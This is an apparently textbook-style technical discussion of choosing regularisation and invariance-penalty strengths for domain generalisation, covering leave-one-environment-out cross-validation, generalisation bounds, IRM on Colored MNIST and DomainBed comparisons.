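Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation scores models trained on $m-1$ environments, but the final model trains on all $m$. An extra environment usually improves the model, so the score tends to underestimate how well the final model performs. Ordinary cross-validation can reduce this bias by using more, smaller folds, but Leinonen and colleagues note that this isn't possible here because more folds would require more environments.

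Equal pessimism about every candidate would be harmless, but the best strength can itself depend on the number of environments, as the toy case with hospitals shows. Suppose the hospitals' best weights are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and each hospital supplies unlimited data. Training on $m$ hospitals with penalty $\lambda w^2$ gives an expected loss at a new hospital of

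$$\tau^2 + \frac{\lambda^2\mu^2 + \tau^2/m}{(1+\lambda)^2},$$

which is lowest at $\lambda^* = \tau^2/(m\mu^2)$. The penalty is useful because the average of a few hospitals is a noisy guide to the next one, and with more hospitals there is less noise to suppress. Cross-validation aims at the best value for $m-1$ hospitals, which is too large by a factor of $m/(m-1)$. This factor is 1.5 for three hospitals and 1.11 for ten. If the pool contains only 0.01, 0.1 and 1, an error of this size will seldom change the choice.

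The problem is worse with two training environments, because each inner fit uses only one. An invariance penalty then has no differences between environments to penalise, so every value of $\lambda$ gives the same model, apart from random variation in training. This happens with Colored MNIST, which has three environments, one of which is the test environment.

### Few environments, however many examples

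Let $\tau$ now be the standard deviation of a model's true accuracy across environments, and let $s$ be the standard error of a measured accuracy within one environment. If we ignore the correlation that arises because the inner models share training data, the standard error of the mean score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{m}}.$$

More labelled examples reduce $s$ but leave $\tau$ unchanged. With an accuracy near 80%, $\tau = 10$ points and 1,500 labelled examples for scoring, the standard error is 5.9 points if the examples come from three environments (500 each) and 3.1 points if they come from twelve (125 each). Unlimited examples from the same three environments would reduce the 5.9 points only to 5.8.

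Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings: 600 segments from 30 people are 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Repeating the cross-validation with different random splits does not add more units. Environments should also be counted separately only if they are distinct. Leinonen and colleagues merged databases that came from the same place, which left them with five sources. Had they not merged them, leaving one out would have left a very similar one in the training data, and the score would have been too high.

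Cross-validation chooses between regularisation strengths less reliably when the advantage of one over another varies more between environments. With three environments, cross-validation gives only three measurements of that advantage.

Even that uncertainty is hard to quantify. Geras and Sutton prove that no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of the score, even if the environments are treated as fixed and only the examples vary. Errors in one fold are correlated because they come from the same trained model, and a single dataset provides only one such model per fold, so the typical error cannot be separated from chance variation in that model's error. They propose estimators that are better but still biased. A confidence interval built on these would account for the sampling of new examples from the same environments, but not for the draw of a new environment.

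### The winner's score

The equation for the expected score holds for a $\lambda$ fixed in advance, but the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, as explained earlier for the oracle. If the difference between two candidates' scores has a standard error of 3 points, the best of 20 equally good candidates will score about $1.87\times 3/\sqrt{2}\approx 4$ points above its true value. Training on one fewer environment lowers the score and picking the maximum raises it, but there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel.

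A laboratory that wants a fair estimate of the deployed model's performance must therefore also run the outer loop on its own data. With three hospitals, holding one out leaves two for the inner loop, and each inner fit trains on only one. The resulting estimate is a poor guide to how a model trained on all three will perform. With ten hospitals, each inner fit trains on eight, so the estimate is much more informative about the final model.

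### Keeping the strength comparable

A value of $\lambda$ chosen on $m-1$ environments is useful on $m$ only if it means the same thing in both. Many training objectives add up the losses over $n$ examples and then add a penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + c\,\lVert w\rVert^2 \;=\; n\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + \frac{c}{n}\lVert w\rVert^2\right).$$

The regularisation strength relative to the average loss is $c/n$ for $n$ training patches, so it rises when a hospital is left out. With three hospitals of 1,000 patches each and $c=30$, it is 0.015 in every inner fit but 0.010 in the final one. Differences in hospital size make this worse. If one hospital supplies 8,000 of 10,000 patches, leaving it out multiplies the effective strength by five, while leaving out a hospital with 1,000 patches multiplies it by 1.11. The score for a single value of $c$ would then average results from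 fits with very different effective strengths.

Dividing the summed loss by $n$ solves this. Li and colleagues train their linear classifiers, support vector machines, to minimise

$$\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

so that $1/C$ plays the part of $\lambda$. They give the varying number of training examples as the reason.

Normalisation keeps the meaning of $\lambda$ constant, but the best value can still change with $m$. In the toy case, the best value falls in proportion to $1/m$. When all hospitals have the same number of patches, the unnormalised sum reduces the effective strength by exactly the right factor. When they don't, the reduction depends on the number of patches instead of the number of hospitals. It is cleaner to normalise first and then, if a correction seems worthwhile, multiply the chosen $\lambda$ by $(m-1)/m$. That factor comes from the toy case and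 may not suit a neural network.

Neural networks usually train on small batches and average the loss within each batch, so the strength of the penalty relative to the loss at each step doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The number of steps must also stay the same. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a smaller dataset means fewer steps, so weight decay is applied fewer times.

The size of an invariance penalty can also depend on the number of training environments. Some penalties, like that of Vardi and colleagues, compare every pair of training hospitals. The final fit uses three hospitals, which form three pairs, while each inner fit uses two, which form one. A penalty summed over pairs could therefore be about three times as large in the final fit as in the inner fits. Averaging over pairs avoids this.

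### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has training environments A, B and C and considers three regularisation strengths. Columns A to C give the accuracy in each environment when it is left out of training, and the next three columns combine those accuracies. The last two columns give the final model's accuracy in two possible test environments, D and E, which the laboratory cannot see. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

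| Strength | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | 78 | 56 | 72.0 | 56 | 60.6 | 81 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 77 | 62 | **73.0** | 62 | 65.1 | 80 | 58 |
| 1 | 74 | 72 | 67 | 71.0 | **67** | **68.1** | 73 | 65 |

The standard deviation is the population version, which divides by the number of environments. For strength 0.1, the accuracies differ from their mean by 7, 4 and −11, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(49+16+121)/3}\approx 7.9$.

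Selecting by the mean gives a strength of 0.1, while selecting by the minimum or by the mean minus standard deviation gives 1. If the test environment is D, the oracle selects 0.01 and reaches 81%, so a strength of 0.1 has a regret of 1 point and a strength of 1 has a regret of 8 points. If the test environment is E, the oracle selects 1 and reaches 65%, so a strength of 0.1 has a regret of 7 points and a strength of 1 has none.

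The better aggregate depends on how often environments like D and E occur. If both are equally likely, strengths 0.1 and 1 each average 69%, compared with 73% for the oracle. If D is more likely than E, 0.1 has the higher average. In the training data, A and B behave rather like D, and C rather like E, which suggests that two environments in three resemble D. In that case, 0.1 would average 72.7% and 1 would average 70.3%.

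Three environments are too few to rely on that proportion. On average, 0.1 is one point better than 0.01, with a standard error of 2.5 points. It is six points better in C, but two points worse in A and one point worse in B. Without C, 0.01 would have had the better mean and been selected.

### Mean, minimum or mean minus deviation

The mean suits a laboratory that cares about average accuracy over future environments, and it is the only one of the three aggregates that Geras and Sutton's result covers.

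The minimum suits someone who cares most about the worst environment, such as a regulator who requires a certain accuracy at every hospital. But a new environment can be harder than all three training environments. If it is drawn from the same $Q$, the chance of this is roughly one in four, because each of the four environments is about equally likely to be the hardest. In the example, strength 1 has a minimum accuracy of 67% across the training environments but reaches only 65% in E.

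The mean minus standard deviation is a compromise, and Cantelli's inequality, which Li and colleagues use in their theory, gives it a meaning. For any distribution of accuracies, at least a fraction $1-\kappa$ of environments have an accuracy no lower than

$$\text{mean} - \sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

Subtracting one standard deviation corresponds to $\kappa = 1/2$, so it guarantees the stated accuracy in at least half of all environments. Guaranteeing it in at least nine in ten requires subtracting three standard deviations. These guarantees use the true mean and standard deviation under $Q$, and estimates of both from three environments are poor.

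Li and colleagues argue that a separate worst-case criterion is unnecessary, because the strength that minimises their bound on average loss also minimises their bound on the loss in nearly all environments. The second bound increases with the first because they replace the variance between environments with an upper limit that depends only on the average loss. Two strengths with similar means but very different spreads, such as 0.1 and 1 in the example, therefore get nearly the same bounds. Average and worst-case accuracy could still conflict, though Li and colleagues report little conflict in their experiments.

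Zaveri warns that a minimum or a penalty on variability can be sensitive to noisy measurements. If chance raised the measured accuracy of strength 0.1 in environment C by three points, that strength's mean would rise by 1 point, its mean minus standard deviation by 2.4 and its minimum by 3. The minimum uses only the labels from the worst environment, so its precision depends on how many examples that environment has.

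Noise within environments also inflates the measured spread between them. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict cardiovascular risk, recommends methods from meta-analysis that separate this noise from real variation between environments. Suppose A, B and C have 200 labelled examples each. For strength 1, the three accuracies have a sample variance of 13, and sampling noise alone would produce about 10, so there is little sign of real variation. For strength 0.1, the variance is 93, and noise explains about a tenth of it.

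An environment that is hard for every model, perhaps because its labels are unreliable, affects the aggregates differently. Suppose accuracy in C is 60% at every strength. The minimum is then 60% for every candidate, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The mean still depends on A and B, and a candidate with accuracies of 82% and 78% there beats one with 74% and 72% by 4.7 points. The mean minus standard deviation favours the same candidate by only 1.3 points, because higher accuracy in A and B also widens the gap from C, which raises the standard deviation.

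That preference for uniformity can penalise an improvement. If strength 1 reached 84% in A instead of 74%, with B and C unchanged, its mean minus standard deviation would drop from 68.1 to 67.2. The rule would rank a model higher even though it is worse in one environment and no better in any other, which neither the mean nor the minimum would do.

One way to allow for differences in difficulty between environments is to measure how far each candidate falls short of the best candidate in the same environment. The largest shortfall is 11 points for strength 0.01, 5 for 0.1 and 8 for 1, so minimising the largest shortfall selects 0.1. An environment that is equally hard for every candidate then affects the choice only through noise. However, this criterion allows low accuracy in any environment where no candidate does well, which the regulator may not accept.

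Zaveri also uses a mixture, $(1-\alpha)\times\text{mean} + \alpha\times\text{minimum}$, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 in one version and 0.25 in another. In the example, $\alpha = 0.5$ selects strength 1 and $\alpha = 0.25$ selects 0.1, with the switch at $\alpha = 2/7$. To search for $\lambda$ this way, the user must also choose $\alpha$, and, as with the search range, must do so before seeing any test results. This choice can't be made from the training environments, because $\alpha$ expresses how much average accuracy the user would give up for a better worst case.

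## Choosing how strongly to limit model complexity

Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation takes more compute than pooled validation, so it is worth using only if it finds better regularisation strengths. Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it should do so for complexity penalties such as weight decay. In their account, the best penalty is stronger for a new environment than for familiar ones, and pooled validation tunes the penalty for familiar ones. Their experiments with linear classifiers agree with the theory, but experiments with deep networks do not, and nobody has yet established why.

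### Two ways to overfit

The theory relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. Take $N$ inputs, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin, and find the predictor in the class $\mathcal F$ that agrees best with those labels. The complexity is the best agreement, averaged over tosses and inputs:

$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

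If the predictors output $\pm1$, a class that can reproduce any labelling has complexity 1, and a class containing a single predictor has complexity 0. For linear predictors whose weight vector has length at most $B$, on inputs of length at most $r$, the complexity is at most $Br/\sqrt N$. A stronger penalty lowers this bound by reducing $B$, and more data lowers it by increasing $N$.

Suppose the $m$ training environments are independent draws from the meta-distribution $Q$ and supply equal numbers of labelled examples, $n$ in total. Suppose also that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than the prediction does. Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues then states that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

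$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+2\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{avg}}(f)$ is the expected loss averaged over all environments in $Q$, $\hat R(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples, and $\delta$ is a small number that sets the confidence level. (Li and colleagues use different letters: $n$ for the number of environments and $m$ for the examples in each, so their $mn$ is the $n$ of this formula.)

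The proof has two steps, each of which fails with probability at most $\delta$. One compares the training loss with the expected loss in the same $m$ environments, and produces the terms in $n$, which account for overfitting to the particular examples. The other compares those $m$ environments with the whole of $Q$, and produces the terms in $m$, which account for overfitting to the particular environments. This step treats each environment as a single data point, so $\mathfrak R_m$ is the complexity on $m$ inputs, one from each environment. Labelling more slides from the same three hospitals shrinks the terms in $n$ but not the terms in $m$.

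### Why this favours a stronger penalty

The two square-root terms are the same for every predictor, so the choice of strength depends only on the trade-off between training loss and complexity. The bound for familiar environments penalises a flexible model only through $\mathfrak R_n$, while the bound for a new environment also does so through $\mathfrak R_m$.

With 3,000 patches from three hospitals, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.018 and $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.577. For linear predictors, using the limit $Br/\sqrt N$, each unit of weight length $B$ therefore adds about 33 times as much to the bound for a new hospital as to the bound for the familiar ones. Training loss falls as $B$ grows, but when each unit of $B$ adds more to the bound, the value of $B$ that minimises the total can only fall or stay the same. A smaller $B$ corresponds to a stronger penalty.

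The same conclusion holds in the toy hospital example, without using a bound. With unlimited data, the best penalty is zero for the training hospitals but, on average, positive for a new hospital.

However, the strength that minimises an upper limit on the loss may not minimise the loss itself. If all hospitals had identical distributions, the same strength would be best for new and familiar hospitals. But the formula would still include $\mathfrak R_m$ and favour a stronger penalty for new ones, because the limit must hold for every possible $Q$, including those under which hospitals differ greatly.

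The bound is also very loose when there are few environments. With three environments and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. That term drops below 1 only with 17 or more environments, and none of the benchmarks described earlier has that many. So the theorem gives a reason to expect stronger penalties to do better, but it can't be used to calculate how strong they should be.

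### Shifts that call for a weaker penalty

Other theoretical work reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, when the test distribution may differ in any way from the training distribution. They derive conditions that determine whether the best $\lambda$ is positive or negative. They describe the best $\lambda$ as typically smaller under a shift than without one. It can even be negative, which rewards large weights. With fewer features than examples, the best $\lambda$ in their analysis is always positive when there is no shift, but it can be negative when the way the outcome depends on the features changes.

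The toy case shows how a negative penalty can be best. Training gives the weight $2/(1+\lambda)$, so for the hospital whose best weight is 3, the best choice is $\lambda=-1/3$. If the effect is stronger in the new environment than in the training data, shrinking the weight moves it away from the best value.

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) reports similar results for linear regression on randomly generated nonlinear features, when only the distribution of the inputs changes. The best regularisation strength can also be negative here, and it generally depends on the shift, except under one assumption.

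This is consistent with Theorem 1, which averages over environments drawn from the same $Q$ as the training ones, whereas Patil and colleagues consider one particular test distribution. If some hospitals need larger weights than the training average, others need smaller ones, and nobody knows which kind comes next, some shrinkage can be best on average but still wrong for many individual hospitals. Regularising more for new environments is therefore not a safe general rule, and the strength has to be chosen using data.

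### Linear models on fixed features

To test the theory, Li and colleagues used a model in which a single number controls complexity. They extracted fixed image features using networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns without labels. They then trained a linear support vector machine on these features with the objective given earlier, in which a lower $C$ means a stronger penalty. They tried every whole-number value of $\log_2 C$ from $-10$ to 10, so $C$ ranged from about 0.001 to 1,024.

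They used six benchmarks: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, SVIRO, Terra Incognita and Rotated MNIST. Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits in six environments, each with a different rotation angle. For the selection experiment on this dataset, they used raw pixels instead of DINO features.

Li and colleagues first ran an exhaustive sweep over $C$ in two conditions. In one, they trained on all environments and tested on new examples from those same environments. In the other, they left one environment out of training and tested on it. They kept the amounts of training and test data the same in both conditions, and averaged over five random splits of the data and every choice of left-out environment. Accuracy rose and then fell as $C$ increased, as expected from underfitting at low $C$ and overfitting at high $C$. The best $C$ was always lower for a new environment than for familiar ones.

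That sweep amounts to oracle selection. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues selected $C$ using only training environments, either by leaving environments out or by a cross-validated form of pooled validation. The table gives average accuracy in the test environments for the larger of their two DINO networks (ViT-B8) and for the raw pixels. The last two columns give the average natural logarithm of the selected $C$.

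| Benchmark | Accuracy, leave-one-out (%) | Accuracy, pooled (%) | $\ln C$, leave-one-out | $\ln C$, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 | −1.73 | 1.56 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| Office-Home | 73.6 | 73.1 | −0.17 | 1.04 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 | 0.21 | 4.85 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 | −0.17 | 5.37 |
| Rotated MNIST | 71.6 | 71.2 | 4.97 | 6.82 |

Leaving environments out selected a stronger penalty on every benchmark, and did so again on all five with the smaller DINO network (ViT-S8). With that network, accuracy rose by 4.0 points on Terra Incognita, 3.2 on SVIRO and 1.4 on PACS, and fell by 0.1 on Office-Home and 0.2 on VLCS.

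Accuracy improved more when the two selections were further apart. On VLCS, the selections were nearly the same, and so were the accuracies. On Terra Incognita, pooled validation selected a $C$ about 250 times as large as the other method did, probably because camera traps stay in one place. Validation photos from a familiar location share its background with the training photos, so a classifier that has learned the background in detail loses no accuracy on them. SVIRO has the same structure, with car interiors instead of landscapes, and the selected values differed by a factor of about 100.

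In these experiments, the effect of leaving environments out varied widely between environments, and the benefit came mostly from preventing occasional bad failures. On Terra Incognita with the larger network, it improved accuracy at three of the four locations, by 15.0 points at one of them, and reduced it by 2.8 points at the fourth. The mean gain of 6.6 points has a standard error of about 3.6 if the four locations are treated as independent. On SVIRO, it improved accuracy for six of the ten vehicles, by up to 5.7 points, and the losses on the other four were at most 1.1 points. With the smaller network, accuracy rose for five vehicles and fell for five, but the gains included 14.7 points on one vehicle and 12.6 on another, while no loss exceeded 3.7.

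### Why DomainBed found the opposite

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported that pooled validation does better than leaving environments out, across several datasets and algorithms. For ERM, it was ahead by 2.4 points on PACS and 1.0 on Terra Incognita, whereas with linear models it had been 3.7 and 6.6 points behind. Li and colleagues, who call their own result decisive, attribute Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding to inaccurate tuning. They consider 20 random trials and three repetitions far too few for deep networks, whose complexity depends on the learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and more.

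The complaint about the search is reasonable. If each of four hyperparameters has a low, a middle and a high range, there are 81 combinations, and 20 draws can cover at most a quarter of them. Training is noisy too, so a good setting can score badly by chance.

Noise and sparse search affect both rules, so they can explain the result only if they harm leave-one-environment-out cross-validation more. They might, because leave-one-environment-out cross-validation discards its networks and retrains with the winning setting, losing the benefit of any training run that happened to go well. Under pooled validation, the researcher keeps the network that scored well, so a good run stays useful. The leave-one-environment-out score also depends on only a few environments. Li and colleagues do not make this argument, and they did not test whether better tuning would reverse the result.

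Their experiment differs from DomainBed's in several ways at once:

| | Li and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | A linear classifier on fixed features | A whole network |
| Hyperparameters | $C$ alone | Several |
| Candidate pool | 21 evenly spaced values of $\log_2 C$ | 20 random combinations |
| Training objective | Convex, so no bad local minima | Not convex, and the result varies with the random start |

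Any of these could be responsible. A single convex problem with one hyperparameter is about the easiest case for any selection rule, so success there does not show that the rule would work for deep networks with a better search.

The range of candidates may matter as much as the noise. The linear pool included extremely weak penalties, and on Rotated MNIST pooled validation selected the weakest, $C=1{,}024$, for most test environments. If DomainBed's pools contained few candidates that overfit the training environments so badly, pooled validation was less likely to select a bad one.

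A direct test would keep DomainBed's networks and selection rules and increase only the number of settings and the number of training runs per setting. If Li and colleagues are right, leave-one-environment-out cross-validation should then overtake pooled validation. The closest test so far is Zaveri's, which averaged scores over repeated runs of partly retrained networks. Re-ranking a pooled-validation shortlist by performance on left-out environments gave no reliable gain on Terra Incognita or SVIRO. This is some evidence against the noise explanation, though the shortlist makes the selection rule different from plain leave-one-environment-out cross-validation.

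Li and colleagues do have indirect evidence from neural networks. They used DomainBed to train small two-layer networks on fixed features, with ERM and several other algorithms and five random settings for each, and measured the complexity of each network after training as

$$\lVert V\rVert_F\,\big(\lVert U-U^0\rVert_F+\lVert U^0\rVert_2\big).$$

$U$ and $V$ are the weight matrices of the first and second layers, and $U^0$ is the random starting value of $U$. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The measure therefore grows as training moves the weights away from their starting values.

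Accuracy in unseen environments tended to rise and then fall with this measure of complexity, whichever algorithm trained the network. Li and colleagues also checked a single ERM run every 300 steps up to 15,000 and found a similar curve. Over a similar range of complexity, ERM and the other algorithms covered a similar range of accuracy, about six points on PACS. Li and colleagues conclude that complexity is the main determinant of performance, and that earlier comparisons of algorithms partly reflected how well each one happened to be tuned.

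The second point is persuasive, but the first is harder to establish because the networks also differ in learning rate, algorithm and training time, any of which could affect accuracy in other ways. The experiment also compares networks, not selection rules, so it does not explain why pooled validation did better in DomainBed.

### One strength for the average and the worst case

The claim of Li and colleagues that one strength serves both the average and the worst case depends, as mentioned earlier, on replacing the variance in Cantelli's inequality with an upper limit. That limit is the mean loss: because the loss lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than the loss itself, so the variance cannot exceed the mean. If $A$ is an upper limit on the mean, such as the right-hand side of Theorem 1, then with probability at least $1-(2\delta+\kappa)$ a randomly drawn environment $e$ satisfies

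$$R_e(f)\le A+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,A}.$$

The strength that minimises $A$ minimises this limit as well, but it need not minimise the loss in the worst environments.

Suppose a strong penalty gives a loss of 0.20 in every environment, while a weak one gives 0.10 in nine environments out of ten and 1.00 in the tenth. The weak penalty has the lower mean, 0.19. With $\kappa=0.1$ and the true means in place of $A$, the formula gives 1.50 for the weak penalty and 1.54 for the strong one, so choosing the lower figure selects the weak penalty. Both figures exceed 1, so they rule nothing out. Cantelli's inequality with the true variances gives 1.00 for the weak penalty and 0.20 for the strong one, which favours the strong penalty.

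The conflict did not appear in the linear experiments, where the $C$ that maximised accuracy in the worst left-out environment was close to the one that maximised average accuracy. Compared with pooled validation, selecting by the mean also raised the lowest accuracy among the test environments from 32.4% to 39.9% on Terra Incognita and from 90.2% to 94.2% on SVIRO (both with the larger network). This is useful practical evidence, but each benchmark has few environments, so a single one can determine the worst case. On PACS, for example, accuracy on sketches was between 44% and 46% under both rules and with both networks, while accuracy on every other style was at least 62%.

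### What the current version keeps

The paper now has a new title, another author and largely new content. The current version, from May 2024, is *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022). It keeps the two complexity terms and the conclusion that a new environment calls for a simpler model. Gouk and colleagues write that the best course is "to heavily regularise the model" if all one knows is that the environments share the same relation between inputs and labels. The original theorem allowed environments to differ in any way, including in this relation.

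The high-probability bound has also changed, apparently by mistake. Its sampling term now shrinks with the total number of examples, and the separate term for the number of environments is missing. Suppose a class contains one fixed predictor that is always right in half of all environments and always wrong in the other half. Its complexity is zero and its average loss is 0.5. With three training environments, the chance that it is right in all of them is one in eight, and in that case the training loss is zero however many examples there are. With enough examples, the new formula at 95% confidence would give this outcome a probability of at most 5%. The 2022 formula, which has a term in $m$, and the new version's bound on the expected gap both avoid this problem.

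Gouk and colleagues also show that, on the hardest problems, no learning algorithm can guarantee that its shortfall from the best predictor in the class shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$, up to a constant. ERM already achieves this rate, so they conclude that no general-purpose method can do substantially better. They acknowledge that real problems may differ from the hardest ones, so a method that exploits something specific about hospitals or cameras could still outperform ERM.

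Gouk and colleagues also analyse two cases that matter more for choosing $\lambda$, in which the environments are known to be similar. If the distance between any two environments is below a known limit, that limit can replace the complexity term for environments, and it does not depend on $\lambda$. If every environment contains the same kinds of input, with probabilities that differ by at most a factor $\rho$, the loss in a new environment is at most $\rho$ times the average loss in the training environments. Because $\rho$ multiplies both training loss and complexity, the best trade-off between them is the same as for familiar environments. In both cases, there is no longer a theoretical reason for extra regularisation. For the second case, they advise choosing a class of models that can represent the true labelling well. With such a class, a large dataset from a single environment can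 be enough.

In the new version, Gouk and colleagues replaced the experiments with support vector machines, the comparison of selection rules and the worst-case theorem with a small experiment on the choice of model class, without giving a reason. They placed handwritten digits at different positions in a larger image, with each position as an environment, and rotated some of the digits. They varied the number of training environments while keeping the number of examples constant. A convolutional network that ignores position by design needed very few environments when rotations were rare, but a network without that property needed many more, however rare the rotations were.

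## Choosing how strongly to enforce invariance

In the experiments on model complexity, the choice of selection rule usually changed accuracy by a few points. It can matter far more with an invariance penalty. On Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), both rules that use only training environments can select a model with 10% accuracy, while guessing would score 50%.

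### How IRM measures invariance

A predictor turns an input into a representation, which a classifier then turns into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. With the cow pictures, the representation can keep the animal's shape but must drop the green background.

Enforcing this exactly is hard, since every change to the representation calls for a new search for the best classifier in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, keeps the classifier fixed and checks only whether multiplying all predictions by a constant $w$ would lower the loss. It minimises

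$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2 .$$

The derivative is zero in environment $e$ if the predictions have the best scale there. It is negative if more extreme predictions would do better and positive if less extreme ones would. The penalty is therefore small only if the same scale suits every training environment.

### Building Colored MNIST

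The benchmark starts from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues construct it in three steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. The result is the label that the model has to predict.
3. Colour the image red if this label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour of a random share of the images. The share is 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

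Colour therefore agrees with the label for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of test images. The link between shape and label is the same in every environment, but because some labels were flipped, a classifier that identifies every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. The table gives the expected accuracy of four simple predictors, in per cent.

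| Predictor | 90% environment | 80% environment | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (red means 1) | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Opposite colour (red means 0) | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Same answer for every image | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the pooled training data, colour is right in 65% of the cases where shape and colour disagree. A network that receives both signals therefore gets the highest training accuracy by always following colour and ignoring shape.

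The original results match this. ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the reversed one, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.0% in the reversed environment.

A small calculation shows how the penalty does this. Write labels and colours as $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. A predictor that outputs $c$ times the colour has the derivative $c\,(c-(2a-1))$ in an environment where colour agrees with the label with probability $a$. The best $c$ is 0.8 in the 90% environment and 0.6 in the 80% environment. ERM restricted to colour gives $c = 0.7$, with derivatives of $-0.07$ and $+0.07$ and a penalty of 0.0098. The best multiple of the shape signal is 0.5 in both environments, so a predictor that outputs that multiple has zero penalty.

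Summed over the two environments, the loss is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so colour has the lower objective until $\lambda$ reaches about 25, and shape does beyond that. A network can mix the two signals, so the real transition is less sharp. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues analysed this two-signal version of the benchmark in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) and confirmed that enforcing the penalty exactly gives the shape predictor.

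### Why the left-out environment favours colour

Suppose a laboratory has the 90% and 80% environments and wants to choose $\lambda$ for an unknown third. Under leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, a colour predictor scores 80% and 90% on the held-out environments, averaging 85%, while a shape predictor scores 75% on both. Pooled validation gives the same averages. In the reversed environment, the colour predictor scores 10% and the shape predictor 75%.

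Combining the accuracies more cautiously does not help, because colour is more accurate than shape in both environments that the laboratory can observe. The minimum accuracy is 80% for colour and 75% for shape, and the mean minus one standard deviation gives the same two numbers.

Adding a training environment helps only if colour predicts the label poorly enough there. If colour agreed with the label for 72% of images in a third environment, its mean accuracy across the three would be 80.7%, still well above shape's 75%. Its minimum accuracy would be 72%, so selecting by the minimum would now favour shape.

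### What remains of the penalty in one environment

With only two training environments, each inner fit trains on just one, so an invariance penalty has no second environment to compare it with. The result then depends on which penalty is used.

Variance risk extrapolation penalises the variance of the losses $R_1,\dots,R_m$ across environments. With only one environment, this variance is zero for every predictor, so $\lambda$ has no effect.

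Anchor regression, a linear method, penalises the squared mean error in each environment. If there is only one training environment and no other penalty acts on the intercept, the intercept that minimises the squared error makes the mean error zero for any choice of slopes. The penalty is then zero, so the ordinary least-squares solution stays optimal however large the penalty's weight.

With a single training environment, the IRMv1 penalty no longer tests for invariance, although it is still nonzero for some predictors. If a predictor minimises the loss in that environment, rescaling it cannot lower the loss further, so the derivative of the loss with respect to scale is zero, and so is the penalty. That predictor therefore remains the best at any $\lambda$. In the 90% environment alone, the colour predictor with $c=0.8$ has a loss of 0.18 and the shape predictor has a loss of 0.375. Both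 have zero penalty, so the colour predictor has the lower objective at every $\lambda$.

In practice, training stops before the network reaches the minimum, so $\lambda$ can still change the result. But cross-validation then measures a side effect that the penalty has on optimisation. A very large $\lambda$ can do harm by keeping the network close to a predictor that outputs zero for every image, because that predictor also has a penalty of zero.

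Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation thus needs at least three training environments before it can say anything about an invariance penalty.

### What DomainBed measured

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn as the test environment. IRM's average score was 51.8% with pooled validation, 36.3% with leave-one-environment-out cross-validation and 70.2% with the oracle. These averages combine two quite different situations, as the results for each test environment show (all figures are percentages).

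| Test environment | ERM, pooled | IRM, pooled | ERM, leave-one-out | IRM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Reversed | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

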